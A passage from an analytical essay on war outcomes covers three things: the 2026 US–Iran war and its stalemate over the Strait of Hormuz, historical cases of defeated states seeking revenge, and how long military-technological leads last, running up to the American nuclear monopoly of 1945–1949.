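Iran's most effective response was to stop most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas passed through the strait before the war. Pape cites early data showing that traffic fell by about 75 per cent. Iran could do this without defeating the US Navy, because a few drones, mines and missiles could make the passage dangerous enough to keep shipowners and insurers away.

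On 8 April the two sides agreed to a ceasefire mediated by Pakistan. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. Later that month, officials told Axios that Trump believed the United States had achieved all it could militarily (*Trump gives Iran days to end power struggle, return to peace talks*, 2026). On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. It lifted both blockades, eased sanctions and gave negotiators 60 days to settle the remaining issues.

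The agreement lasted three weeks. According to Gulf News' *Trump's 60-day Iran deadline expires. The war goes on*, Iran read the agreement as giving it authority over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and attacked vessels that used channels outside its waters. The United States responded with strikes on southern Iran. A truce on 28 June did not hold, and the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. A week later, the United States restored its blockade and Iran struck countries that hosted American forces, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran's attacks on ships* (2026).

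The memorandum had also postponed the hardest question, which was what to do with Iran's enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* reported in the spring that Iran had 440 kilograms enriched almost to weapons grade and that Trump insisted Iran hand it over. Iran's position resembles that of a defeated army that has to give up its weapons before it receives its reward. Israel and the United States had attacked twice in nine months while nuclear talks were under way, so Iranian leaders had little reason to think that giving up the uranium would make them safe. Trump could fairly reply that Iran might use the stockpile to build a bomb as soon as the pressure stopped.

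### Hezbollah's return

The war also revived Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran arms, which Israel appeared to have beaten. In the autumn of 2024 Israel had blown up thousands of pagers carried by Hezbollah members, killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, destroyed many of its rockets and invaded southern Lebanon. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire on poor terms that November. Israel went on bombing it and kept some troops in the south, but Hezbollah hardly fired back for fifteen months.

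On 2 March 2026 Hezbollah launched rockets and missiles at Israel in retaliation for Khamenei's killing, calling this a defensive act after more than a year of Israeli attacks. Israel sent ground troops into Lebanon the next day and began to occupy the south. In June, India TV News' *Iran signals greater control over Strait of Hormuz, asks ships to register* (2026) reported that the fighting in Lebanon had delayed the American talks with Iran.

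Fifteen quiet months were therefore little evidence of whether Hezbollah had accepted its defeat. It was too weak to fight alone. It may have been waiting for a better moment, or it might never have fought again if nobody had attacked its patron. The defeat did lasting damage to its position at home, because the Lebanese government responded to the rockets by banning its military activities. Israel had won largely from the air, but its victory led to the kind of occupation it had tried to avoid.

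### Where the war stood in December 2026

By early December neither the United States nor Iran had yielded. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported on 4 December that Iran's top security official had called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. The American blockade had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels. The US military said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf with 2 billion barrels of oil, about as much as passed through the strait in a hundred days before the war. The military had also destroyed two Iranian mine-laying drones in a week. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

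Many observers think Iran turned its weakness into leverage. *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) reported that Trump had come to think more bombing would not change the outcome and might provoke attacks on the Gulf's energy industry. He held off partly because Qatar, Saudi Arabia and other neighbours asked him to, according to *Trump says he will hold off on fresh Iran strikes for now* (Holland, Ehab and Cornwell, 2026). *More trouble in the Strait* (Irish Times, 2026) had already reported in June that Gulf governments were losing faith in American protection. The International Monetary Fund forecast that the economies of Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq would each shrink by about 16 per cent in 2026, according to *What's Trump's strategy now with Iran?* (NPR, 2026). Trump's party lost Congress in November, which his vice president blamed partly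 on the war. Ships had crossed the strait freely before February, so Iran was now bargaining over a waterway it had not controlled when the war began.

Other analysts point to what Iran has lost. American and Israeli strikes sank much of its navy and severely damaged its conventional forces. NPR reports that the US military estimates the blockade had cost Iran at least $25 billion in revenue by mid-November, and that the United Arab Emirates, one of Iran's biggest trading partners, had cut all economic ties with it. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued after the April ceasefire that it was too soon to tell whether the war had advanced American interests. His caution still seems right, because Iran may run short of money before its opponents lose patience, and its threat to shipping becomes less valuable as escorts improve and exporters build routes around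 the strait.

The two readings conflict less than they first appear to, because Iran's strategy did not depend on much of what it lost. The Libertarian Institute's *The Pentagon Has An Air Power Addiction*, an advocacy piece that takes the claim second-hand from CNN, says the Revolutionary Guard's navy kept about half its capabilities, including hundreds or thousands of small boats and unmanned vessels. If that is roughly correct, bombing did less harm to the forces that threatened shipping than to the frigates, which hardly mattered for closing the strait. Like North Vietnam in 1967, Iran had a strategy that offered few good targets. The escorts are closer to denial in Pape's sense than most of the bombing was, because they directly reduce Iran's chance of keeping the strait closed. They have only partly worked, since according to NPR they help Arab states export oil but have not restored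 the trade in liquefied gas, fertiliser and aluminium, or imports to Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain.

The attempt to bring down Iran's government has failed so far. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that a century of bombing has produced solidarity instead of revolt, even among people who fear their rulers. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) makes a similar point about regimes under foreign attack, but expects that the anger behind the winter's protests remains. Iran is an imperfect test of the solidarity argument because its security forces had killed thousands of protesters only weeks before the war, so many people who wanted the government gone may have stayed home out of fear.

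Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told Kayhan Life's *No Deal, No Exit* in May that a deal was impossible because each side believed time was on its side. Reporters were describing the same belief six months later. In bargaining terms, each government expects the other to tire sooner than it will, and a blockade corrects that mistake much more slowly than destroying an army does. In November, Euronews' *Trump says US has 'won' Iran war as Rubio reports no progress* (2026) reported Trump's claim of victory alongside his secretary of state's admission that the talks were stuck. Iran could still fight and had accepted no terms, so the United States' superior weapons had not yet brought a decisive victory.

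## Defeated states that came back for revenge

Iran had not accepted any terms by December 2026. Governments that do sign a peace after losing sometimes intend to keep it only until they are strong again, so the danger to a settlement depends partly on how quickly beaten states recover.

### The phoenix factor

The best-known estimate of how long defeated countries take to recover comes from Organski and Kugler's *The Costs of Major Wars* (1977). They studied 32 cases of countries that had won, lost or stayed neutral in major wars. Using national output to measure power, they compared each country's post-war output with a projection of its pre-war growth. Winners and neutrals ended up close to their projections. Losers fell well behind at first, but the effect of defeat wore off after 15 to 20 years, a pattern Organski and Kugler called the phoenix factor.

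Such a recovery requires unusually fast growth. If an economy had been growing at 3 per cent a year and the war left it 40 per cent below its projected size, it would need to grow at about 6 per cent a year for eighteen years to catch up.

A victor usually dictates terms when the loser is at its weakest. If Organski and Kugler are right, the balance of power a generation later will be roughly what it would have been without the war, but the terms will still reflect the balance at the time of defeat. Powell found that a mismatch between the balance of power and the terms of a settlement makes war more likely, so an imposed settlement may be in most danger about fifteen or twenty years after the victory.

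Later researchers asked why defeated states catch up. The economist Mancur Olson thought that long periods of stability let cartels, unions and lobbies accumulate and slow an economy, and that defeat removes them. Kugler and Arbetman (1989), in *Exploring the “Phoenix Factor” with the Collective Goods Perspective*, tested this explanation and somewhat reluctantly rejected it. Economic destruction was associated with faster recovery, but the destruction of political structures did not help explain recovery any further.

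The recovery was also largely limited to rich countries. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (Kugler, Kook Kang and colleagues, 2013) examined the most severe wars after 1920, including civil wars. All the countries regained their lost population, but only the most developed regained their economic position within a generation. Less developed countries recovered partially, and the poorest fell into lasting poverty traps. Foreign aid made little difference to the richest countries and helped the poorest only when it was massive and sustained.

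Studies with broader samples are even more pessimistic about recovery. IntelliNews reports that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found only 29 per cent of economies regained their pre-war output per head within five years. *The economic consequences of war*, by two of the bank's economists (Chupilkin and Kóczán, 2022), compares each country at war with a weighted mix of peaceful countries that had resembled it beforehand. This is safer than projecting the country's own past growth, which may have been about to change even without the war. The paper finds that losers' output per head fell significantly more than winners'. Even where income per head recovered, the workforce and the stock of buildings and machinery stayed smaller, which matters because a state fights with its total resources.

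*Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026) found much the same after 158 conflicts that ended between 1946 and 2024. People went back to work, but firms struggled to finance new equipment. Where fighting resumed, output did not recover at all, so a poor country that returns to war too early may stay weak.

This does not refute Organski and Kugler, who studied major wars and mostly industrial powers, but it means their twenty-year figure cannot serve as a general forecast. The location of the fighting also matters, because a state that surrenders before its enemies reach its factories has less to rebuild. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that output falls by almost 10 per cent in a country where an average war is fought, while countries that fight abroad see no contraction.

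In Chupilkin and Kóczán's data, defeated states were at war again within six years in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent for victors. These figures count new wars against any opponent, so they do not measure revenge, but they suggest that the well-known cases of defeated states seeking revenge are exceptions.

### Austria after 1866 and France after 1871

Prussia defeated Austria and France within five years under its chief minister, Otto von Bismarck. In 1866 Prussian infantry carried a breech-loading rifle that fired several times as fast as the Austrian muzzle-loader, although Austria had better artillery. At Königgrätz in July, Prussia lost about 9,000 men, while the Austrians and their Saxon allies lost more than 40,000, about half of them prisoners.

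King Wilhelm and his generals wanted to take Austrian land and march on Vienna. Bismarck talked them out of it because he expected to need Austria later. Austria had to leave German affairs to Prussia, pay a modest indemnity and give Venetia to Prussia's ally Italy, but it lost no territory to Prussia.

These terms did not satisfy Austria at once. Emperor Franz Joseph chose as his foreign minister Friedrich von Beust, an old opponent of Bismarck from Saxony, who spent the next few years discussing an alliance with France and Italy. When France went to war with Prussia in 1870, Austria waited to see how the fighting went, and the quick German victories persuaded it to stay out. The Hungarians, who had won self-government within the empire in 1867, also did not want Austria to dominate Germany again. Over the following years Austria-Hungary turned towards the Balkans, where its rival was Russia,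 and in 1879 it signed an alliance with the new German Empire. Bismarck's moderation left that alliance possible, but the hopelessness of seeking revenge and the rivalry with Russia probably did as much to bring it about.

France fared worse. In 1871 Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine, with about 1.5 million people, and demanded five billion francs. The French finished paying ahead of schedule, in September 1873, and the last occupying troops left. Bismarck and his generals wanted the fortresses of Strasbourg and Metz as a barrier. Bismarck argued that the French would seek revenge whatever he took. He had some grounds, because French politicians had demanded "revenge for Sadowa", their name for Königgrätz, a battle in which France had not fought.

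No French government started a war to recover Alsace and Lorraine. France regained its wealth quickly, but its population grew only from about 36 to 39 million by 1911, while Germany's grew from 41 to 65 million. A defeated state can return to its earlier growth path and still fall behind a victor that is growing faster. France therefore needed an ally, and found one in Russia in 1894. Germany attacked France 43 years after the defeat, in a crisis that had begun in the Balkans.

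The harsh peace with France lasted almost as long as the mild one with Austria, which held for 52 years, until Austria-Hungary broke up. But Austria-Hungary used its recovered strength to fight on Germany's side in 1914, whereas France's loss of provinces to Germany had made such a partnership close to impossible.

### Germany from 1919 to 1939

Germany asked for an armistice in October 1918, when its army was close to collapse but still stood on foreign soil. The war had ruined much of northern France but left German industry almost untouched. Many Germans found it easy to believe that politicians had betrayed an undefeated army.

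Under the Treaty of Versailles, Germany lost about 13 per cent of its territory and a tenth of its people. The Allies limited its army to 100,000 men, banned it from having tanks, submarines or an air force, barred its troops from the Rhineland and demanded reparations. The German army soon began to evade the limits, and in the 1920s it secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. The Allied inspectors left in 1927 and the last occupying troops in 1930, five years early.

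Germany made a serious attempt at reconciliation between the wars. Under its foreign minister Gustav Stresemann, it accepted its western borders in 1925 and joined the League of Nations the next year, but it never accepted its new border with Poland. Stresemann died in 1929, the Depression weakened the parties that had supported his policy, and Adolf Hitler came to power in January 1933. Hitler announced conscription in 1935, sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in 1938. In September 1939 he invaded Poland, just over twenty years after the treaty.

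The timing closely fits the phoenix factor. Recovery gave Germany the means to fight, but Hitler wanted an empire in eastern Europe, far more than Germany had lost. Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland, a German-speaking border region that had belonged to Austria before 1918, in the hope of satisfying him. The region contained Czechoslovakia's fortifications, so giving it up made his next demand harder to resist. Concessions can prevent war with a government that wants lost territory back, but they may hasten it if the government's aims grow with its strength.

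### Egypt from 1967 to 1979

On 5 June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Within days the Israeli army had taken the Sinai peninsula, and around 10,000 Egyptian soldiers were dead. Egypt lacked the industry of Germany or France, so it rebuilt its forces with Soviet weapons and advisers. From March 1969 to August 1970 it fought a war of attrition along the Suez Canal, which left borders unchanged.

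President Anwar Sadat offered peace in 1971 in return for a full Israeli withdrawal. Israel refused to go back to the pre-1967 lines. Its leaders thought Egypt could not win a war and so would not start one. Like Japan before 1904, Egypt could not persuade the stronger side that the odds had changed.

On 6 October 1973 Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal while Syria attacked the Golan Heights, which Israel had also taken in 1967. Sadat's army aimed to hold a strip of the east bank rather than reconquer Sinai. The strip was close enough to the canal for Soviet anti-aircraft missiles to protect it, while infantry with portable missiles stopped the Israeli tanks. This worked for about a week. When Egyptian troops advanced beyond their missile cover they lost heavily, and Israeli forces crossed the canal and surrounded one of Egypt's armies before the fighting ended.

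Egypt was losing when the war stopped, but Israel had lost about 2,600 soldiers and could no longer assume that it could hold Sinai without heavy losses. In terms of the bargaining model, Egypt had increased the losses Israel could expect from another war more than it had improved its own chance of winning one. The United States then mediated a series of withdrawals. Sadat went to Jerusalem in 1977, and the two states signed a peace treaty in March 1979. Israel gave back all of Sinai by April 1982.

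The peace has lasted 47 years, through Sadat's assassination in 1981 and several changes of government. Egypt keeps few forces in the part of Sinai nearest Israel, international observers watch the peninsula, and the United States has paid large sums to both sides. Few Egyptians feel warmly towards Israel, so the peace depends more on these arrangements and the return of Sinai than on goodwill. Syria never recovered the Golan Heights and never made peace. Its forces fought Israel in Lebanon in 1982, but without Egypt it did not try again to retake the heights. A defeated state with a territorial grievance may therefore lack the means to act on it.

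### Nagorno-Karabakh, reversed twice

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region that most countries recognise as part of Azerbaijan but whose people were mainly Armenian. Armenians and Azerbaijanis fought over it as the Soviet Union fell apart, and the Armenian side had won by the ceasefire of May 1994. It held the region and much of the land around it, about 14 per cent of Azerbaijan. More than half a million Azerbaijanis had lost their homes there.

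Armenia and Azerbaijan never agreed on a settlement. Armenia's first president, Levon Ter-Petrosyan, argued in 1997 that time favoured Azerbaijan and that Armenia should trade the surrounding districts for peace while it was still ahead. His own ministers opposed him, and he resigned in February 1998. Azerbaijan then grew rich on oil and bought armed drones from Turkey and Israel. In the autumn of 2020 it used them to destroy Armenian tanks, artillery and air defences, and in 44 days it retook most of the territory it had lost. About 7,000 soldiers died. Russia, Armenia's formal ally, arranged a ceasefire and sent peacekeepers but did not fight on Armenia's side.

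In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of Karabakh in about a day, and the Russian peacekeepers did not stop the attack. More than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole population, fled to Armenia. The region itself is now unlikely to rebel because almost nobody remains there, as was the case after some colonial conquests.

The foreign ministers of Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled the text of a peace treaty in Washington on 8 August 2025. Azerbaijan refuses to sign it until Armenia changes its constitution, whose preamble refers to a 1990 document that called for unification with Karabakh. Azerbaijan's foreign minister said in July 2026 that the signing could follow a day after the change (Ashirov, 2026, *Azerbaijan says peace treaty with Armenia could be signed immediately*). By then the two states had marked out nearly 13 kilometres of their border. In October, Azadlıq Radiosu's *Paşinyan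 vaxt qazanmaq üçün referendumu indiki hakimiyyət müddətinin sonuna saxlayacaq* contrasted the Azerbaijani president's warning of a "fragile peace" with Armenian prime minister Nikol Pashinyan's remarks about settling the matter by 2031.

On 23 November Pashinyan published a draft constitution that omits the disputed reference. He needs at least six opposition members of parliament to call a referendum, and the main opposition parties have rejected the draft (Papachristou, 2026, *Armenia proposes new constitution in step towards peace with Azerbaijan*). He won re-election in June despite accusations that he had capitulated, and has promised to resign if voters reject the constitution. On 1 December President Trump signed a declaration that the conflict was over, but the treaty itself was still unsigned the next day, according to PAN.am's *Trump signs declaration on end of Armenian-Azerbaijani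 conflict*.

Azerbaijan is trying to solve a commitment problem by demanding that Armenia change its laws. A later Armenian parliament could reverse the change, but only through another public fight. The demand is also risky, because it gives Armenians who resent the defeat a vote that could block the treaty. Armenia's weakness is probably a larger obstacle to a war of revenge. Azerbaijan has over three times as many people, much more money and a reliable ally in Turkey.

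### What the returning states had in common

| Loser | Main territory lost | Outside help | Next war with the victor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1866 | Venetia, to Italy | None | None before 1918 |
| France, 1871 | Alsace and part of Lorraine | Alliance with Russia from 1894 | After 43 years, when Germany attacked |
| Germany, 1918 | About 13 per cent of the country | Pact with the Soviet Union in 1939 | After nearly 21 years |
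| Egypt, 1967 | Sinai | Soviet arms | After 2 years, and again after 6 |
| Syria, 1967 | Golan Heights | Soviet arms, and Egypt | After 6 years |
| Azerbaijan, 1994 | About 14 per cent of the country | Turkish and Israeli arms | After 26 years |

The four states that attacked had all lost land they regarded as their own, and all had outside help by the time they went to war. Austria, by contrast, had lost only a province whose people were Italian. But many states lose land and never fight to recover it. Mexico had lost about half its territory to the United States by 1848. In 1917 Germany offered to help it recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, but Mexico declined because the United States was by then far too strong to fight.

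Territorial grievances therefore seem to motivate wars of revenge, while the timing depends on when the defeated state has the means to fight. An industrial state can rebuild from its own skills, as Germany did. Egypt and Azerbaijan needed a patron or a valuable export. They only had to find weapons suited to one limited campaign, not overtake their enemies in every respect.

Allies can also keep a defeated state from attacking again. Outside money and monitoring helped keep Egypt at peace after 1979, because it stood to lose both if it attacked. But such guarantees work only if the guarantor is willing to act, and Russia's peacekeepers in Karabakh became ineffective once Russia had other priorities.

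These six well-known cases cannot prove a rule, and they are examples of decisive victory more than of overwhelming technology. Prussia's rifles helped in 1866, but in 1870 France had the better rifle and lost to superior German artillery and organisation. Israel owed much of its success in 1967 to surprise and training. Where the gap in weapons is much wider, the loser may need longer to fight back than these states did.

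### Restraint or enforcement

A victor that fears revenge can demand less from the defeated state or guard against it more heavily. American Foreign Relations reports that Kegley and Raymond describe the choice as one between compassionate and punitive settlements, and people on both sides cite Versailles.

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who had resigned from the British delegation, argued in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919) that Germany could not pay the reparations and that they would ruin Europe. The French economist Étienne Mantoux replied in *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946) that Germany could have paid, since Hitler later spent far more each year on rearmament than the Allies had ever asked for in a year. On this view, the treaty failed because nobody enforced it. France did not respond with force when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, although it still had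 the stronger army.

The settlement after 1945 supports Mantoux in one respect. Germany lost more land than in 1919, and millions of Germans were driven from their homes, yet Germany, under a long occupation, did not start a war of revenge. Harsh terms alone therefore do not produce revanchism. But France did try to enforce Versailles by itself in 1923, when it occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to collect reparations. It did not try again after German workers went on strike, the German currency collapsed, the franc lost value, and Britain and the United States pressed for easier terms.

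*After Victory* (2001), by the American political scientist John Ikenberry, makes the fullest case for restraint by comparing the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won a great war has more power than it will have later. It can use that power to grab what it can, or to build institutions that will still favour it when its lead has shrunk. Weaker states will join only if they believe the leader will neither dominate nor abandon them, so the leader has to accept limits on its own freedom too, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. He thinks democracies are better at it because other governments can see how they make decisions and can lobby them, and because their policies are harder to reverse abruptly.

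Victors can address a defeated state's fear of further demands through restraint and shared institutions. In 1815 the victors left France roughly its old borders, and in 1818 they admitted it to their councils. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson proposed the League of Nations, but the US Senate rejected the treaty, and the guarantee of French security that Britain and the United States had promised lapsed with it. After 1945 the United States tied itself to western Europe and Japan through alliances and economic institutions that have outlasted much of its early lead.

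Randall Schweller, another political scientist, objected in a 2001 review that institutions do not restrain great powers, and that the Soviet threat held the post-war order together. The alliances outlasted the Cold War by decades, which counts against this view. But in Ikenberry's best case, American troops stayed in the defeated countries throughout, so it cannot show that restraint would have worked without them. France after 1815 is a cleaner example because the occupiers left after three years, though the victors kept an alliance against it.

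Restraint and enforcement may depend on each other more than this dispute implies. A victor has to keep its public willing to enforce the terms long after the danger has faded, and people are less willing to fight for terms they have come to see as unfair. By 1936, partly because of Keynes, many people in Britain thought Germany had been treated unfairly, and few would have gone to war to keep German soldiers out of the Rhineland, which was German territory.

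## How long a military lead lasts

A victor that relies on enforcement needs its lead in weapons to last as long as the loser wants to overturn the result. Some leads have lasted three years and others half a century, depending on the weapon, who is trying to catch up, and how much capability that rival needs.

### How rivals close the gap

Buying a better weapon is usually the quickest way to get one. The leading country can refuse to sell, but other producers may sell for the money or to arm the leader's enemies. Governments therefore restrict arms exports, and The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that they need to because technical difficulty alone does not stop weapons from spreading.

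A state that cannot buy a weapon may copy a captured one, steal the designs or invent the weapon itself. Invention becomes easier once the state knows that someone else has succeeded. Having an idea first does not guarantee a lead either. The American air force officer Mark Brow (2017) notes in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* that early radar designs were German, but Britain gained the advantage from radar in the Battle of Britain in 1940.

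The weaker side may not need to match a weapon if it can find a cheap way to make it less effective, as Egypt did with anti-aircraft missiles against Israeli aircraft in 1973.

### Cost, organisation and complexity

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the speed at which a new way of fighting spreads depends largely on its financial intensity, meaning how much money a state needs to adopt it, and on how much organisational capital it requires. Organisational capital is an armed force's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights. The more money or organisational capital an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads.

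E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* gives some of Horowitz's comparisons of military innovations. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation. Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive but require fairly modest changes to an army. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing but is very hard for many groups to adopt. Expensive innovations therefore tend to protect the existing great powers, while cheap ones threaten them. Innovations that require deep reorganisation give the pioneer the longest lead, because a rival can buy equipment much faster than it can retrain its officers.

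The theory's weak point is measuring the capacity to change. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to judge how flexible they were, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, argued that size would be a better measure. It is also easier to say after the event that an army lacked the capacity to change than to predict it.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, specialists in military technology, put more weight on complexity. Their 2019 paper, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compares Germany's effort to match British battleships before the First World War with China's effort to match American stealth fighters. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service less than three years later. China's task was much harder, even with the help of foreign investment, trade and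 large-scale spying.

A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of components, and a tiny fault in one of them can destroy the aircraft. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli's examples include impurities in a cast turbine blade and slight variations in the width of its cooling holes. Stolen drawings may omit such details, which engineers learn by experience, and no single person knows them all. In an article for War on the Rocks, the Gillis quoted the former defence secretary Ashton Carter: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

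The Diplomat's article objected that the Gillis said little about the arms trade, through which even great powers acquire advanced weapons. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had also credited China's progress to better manufacturing combined with foreign components and technology, some bought and some stolen. By about 2021 China was fitting its own engines to its J-20 stealth fighter. The engines took more than thirty years of work, which supports the Gillis' claim that imitation is slow but also shows that a rich and determined rival can eventually succeed at it.

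Their argument applies much less to defeating a weapon than to matching it. Gady told them that a long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over a million dollars, while the newest American aircraft carrier cost more than $13 billion, enough to buy over ten thousand missiles. Mauro Gilli replied that the leader can also force its rivals to spend, as American bombers had made the Soviet Union spend heavily on air defences. He added that China was building carriers itself, so it could not think missiles were enough. Both replies are reasonable, but China may want carriers to use against weaker neighbours and missiles to use against the United States.

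### Ethiopia's rifles and Japan's warships

In April 1868 a British expedition with new breech-loading rifles fought the army of the Ethiopian emperor Tewodros near his fortress at Magdala. About 700 Ethiopians and two British soldiers died. Later Ethiopian rulers sought such rifles, capturing thousands from an Egyptian army in the 1870s and buying more from French and Russian suppliers. Italy, which hoped to make Emperor Menelik II its client, also supplied him with rifles and cannon.

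Italy and Menelik then fell out over a treaty that made Ethiopia a protectorate in the Italian text but not in the Amharic. On 1 March 1896 some 17,500 Italian and Eritrean troops advanced on Menelik's army at Adwa. He had about 100,000 men, most with rifles, and around forty cannon. The Italian columns lost touch with one another, and about 6,000 of their men died. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence in October.

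Ethiopia made hardly any of the weapons it used against Italy at Adwa in 1896. It needed competing sellers, money to pay them, and a ruler who could feed and move a huge army. A state that matches its rivals by buying weapons has to keep buying them. In October 1935 Italy ended 39 years of peace by invading again. It used aircraft, tanks and mustard gas against an Ethiopian army that had few modern weapons, and took the capital within eight months.

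Japan took longer to adopt Western weapons and methods, but its reforms went further. In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived near the capital with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The government could not match these ships and signed a treaty the next year. Western warships bombarded two rebellious domains, Satsuma and Choshu, in 1863 and 1864. Both then bought modern arms, and in 1868 their leaders overthrew the shogun, the military ruler. The new government introduced conscription in 1873 and hired French and then German instructors for the army and British ones for the navy.

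China had also bought modern ships, including two German-built battleships larger than anything Japan had. Japan's better-trained fleet defeated China's off the mouth of the Yalu river in 1894, which fits Horowitz's emphasis on organisation. On 27 and 28 May 1905 the Japanese navy destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima. About 5,000 Russians and fewer than 120 Japanese died. Japan had learned to use the best weapons before it could make them. All four of its battleships at Tsushima came from British yards, and it did not launch one of its own until the following year.

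### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For those four years only the United States had the bomb, yet it never gained control over its main rival. In that time the Soviet Union increased its control over eastern Europe and blockaded an American garrison in Berlin.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the totals.

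| Year | American nuclear weapons | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

Delivering atomic bombs was also difficult, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of Soviet behaviour under the American atomic monopoly. Until the middle of 1948 only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon. All the teams together could prepare two a day, so preparing the whole 1948 stockpile would have taken about 25 days. Late that year General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a simulated attack. Half of the 303 runs missed by more than three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy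 its target.

Meanwhile the Soviet army had about 175 divisions, with 30 to 35 of them in eastern Europe outside the Soviet Union. The British estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers could muster about ten. American intelligence thought the Soviets could overrun continental Europe in six months, and some analysts thought they could do it in two.

American planners did not expect the bomb to make up for this. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population behind its government (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes the war plan the chiefs approved that December. They expected to lose western Europe, bomb the Soviet Union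 from Britain and other bases, and then fight their way back as in 1944. Soviet planners seem to have imagined much the same war.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, speaking for the United States, proposed that an international agency control atomic energy. The agency would inspect every country, and no state could veto punishments for violations. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the United States would give up its bombs in stages, completing each stage only after the matching controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet Union made its own proposal, and it insisted throughout on banning the bomb first.

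The United States and the Soviet Union faced a commitment problem over disarmament. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its secret sites to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would give up its bombs before it could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building any. On 30 December the United Nations commission backed Baruch's terms by ten votes to none (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*), with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

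Better terms might not have stopped the Soviet bomb program. Stalin agreed in November 1946 to propose permanent international inspection, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for the Soviet side, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

### Proposals for preventive war

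A state that expects to lose a monopoly has a motive to attack first. Gentile shows that this idea was common among American officers. In 1947 the board evaluating the Bikini atomic tests urged the government to be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the board's report to President Truman and marked the paragraphs on striking first for his attention, because the decision was political.

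The most public calls for preventive war came in 1950, when the American nuclear monopoly was already over. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him from his post. Truman, who later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," rejected the idea.

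In a letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, recalled urging an alliance that would threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted inspection. He expected the Soviet army to overrun western Europe and thought atomic bombs could not stop it. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote.

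Scholars still argue over whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994) separates a call for war now from a call for war if the Soviets refused certain terms, and *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* concludes that Russell wanted only a conditional threat, meant to prevent war. But M. M. Sibthorp, who organised a speech by Russell in 1948, confirmed in *Philosophic doubt* (1970) that Russell had argued for striking Russia before it had the bomb. Russell told the BBC in 1959 that the charge was "entirely true", as The Spectator (1996) recalled. The letter narrows the gap between the two readings, because Russell also told Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, which brings his threat close to a proposal to fight.

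### Berlin and the Soviet bomb

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States and Britain supplied more than two million people by air for almost a year, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. In July 1948 Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, but Holloway notes that these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

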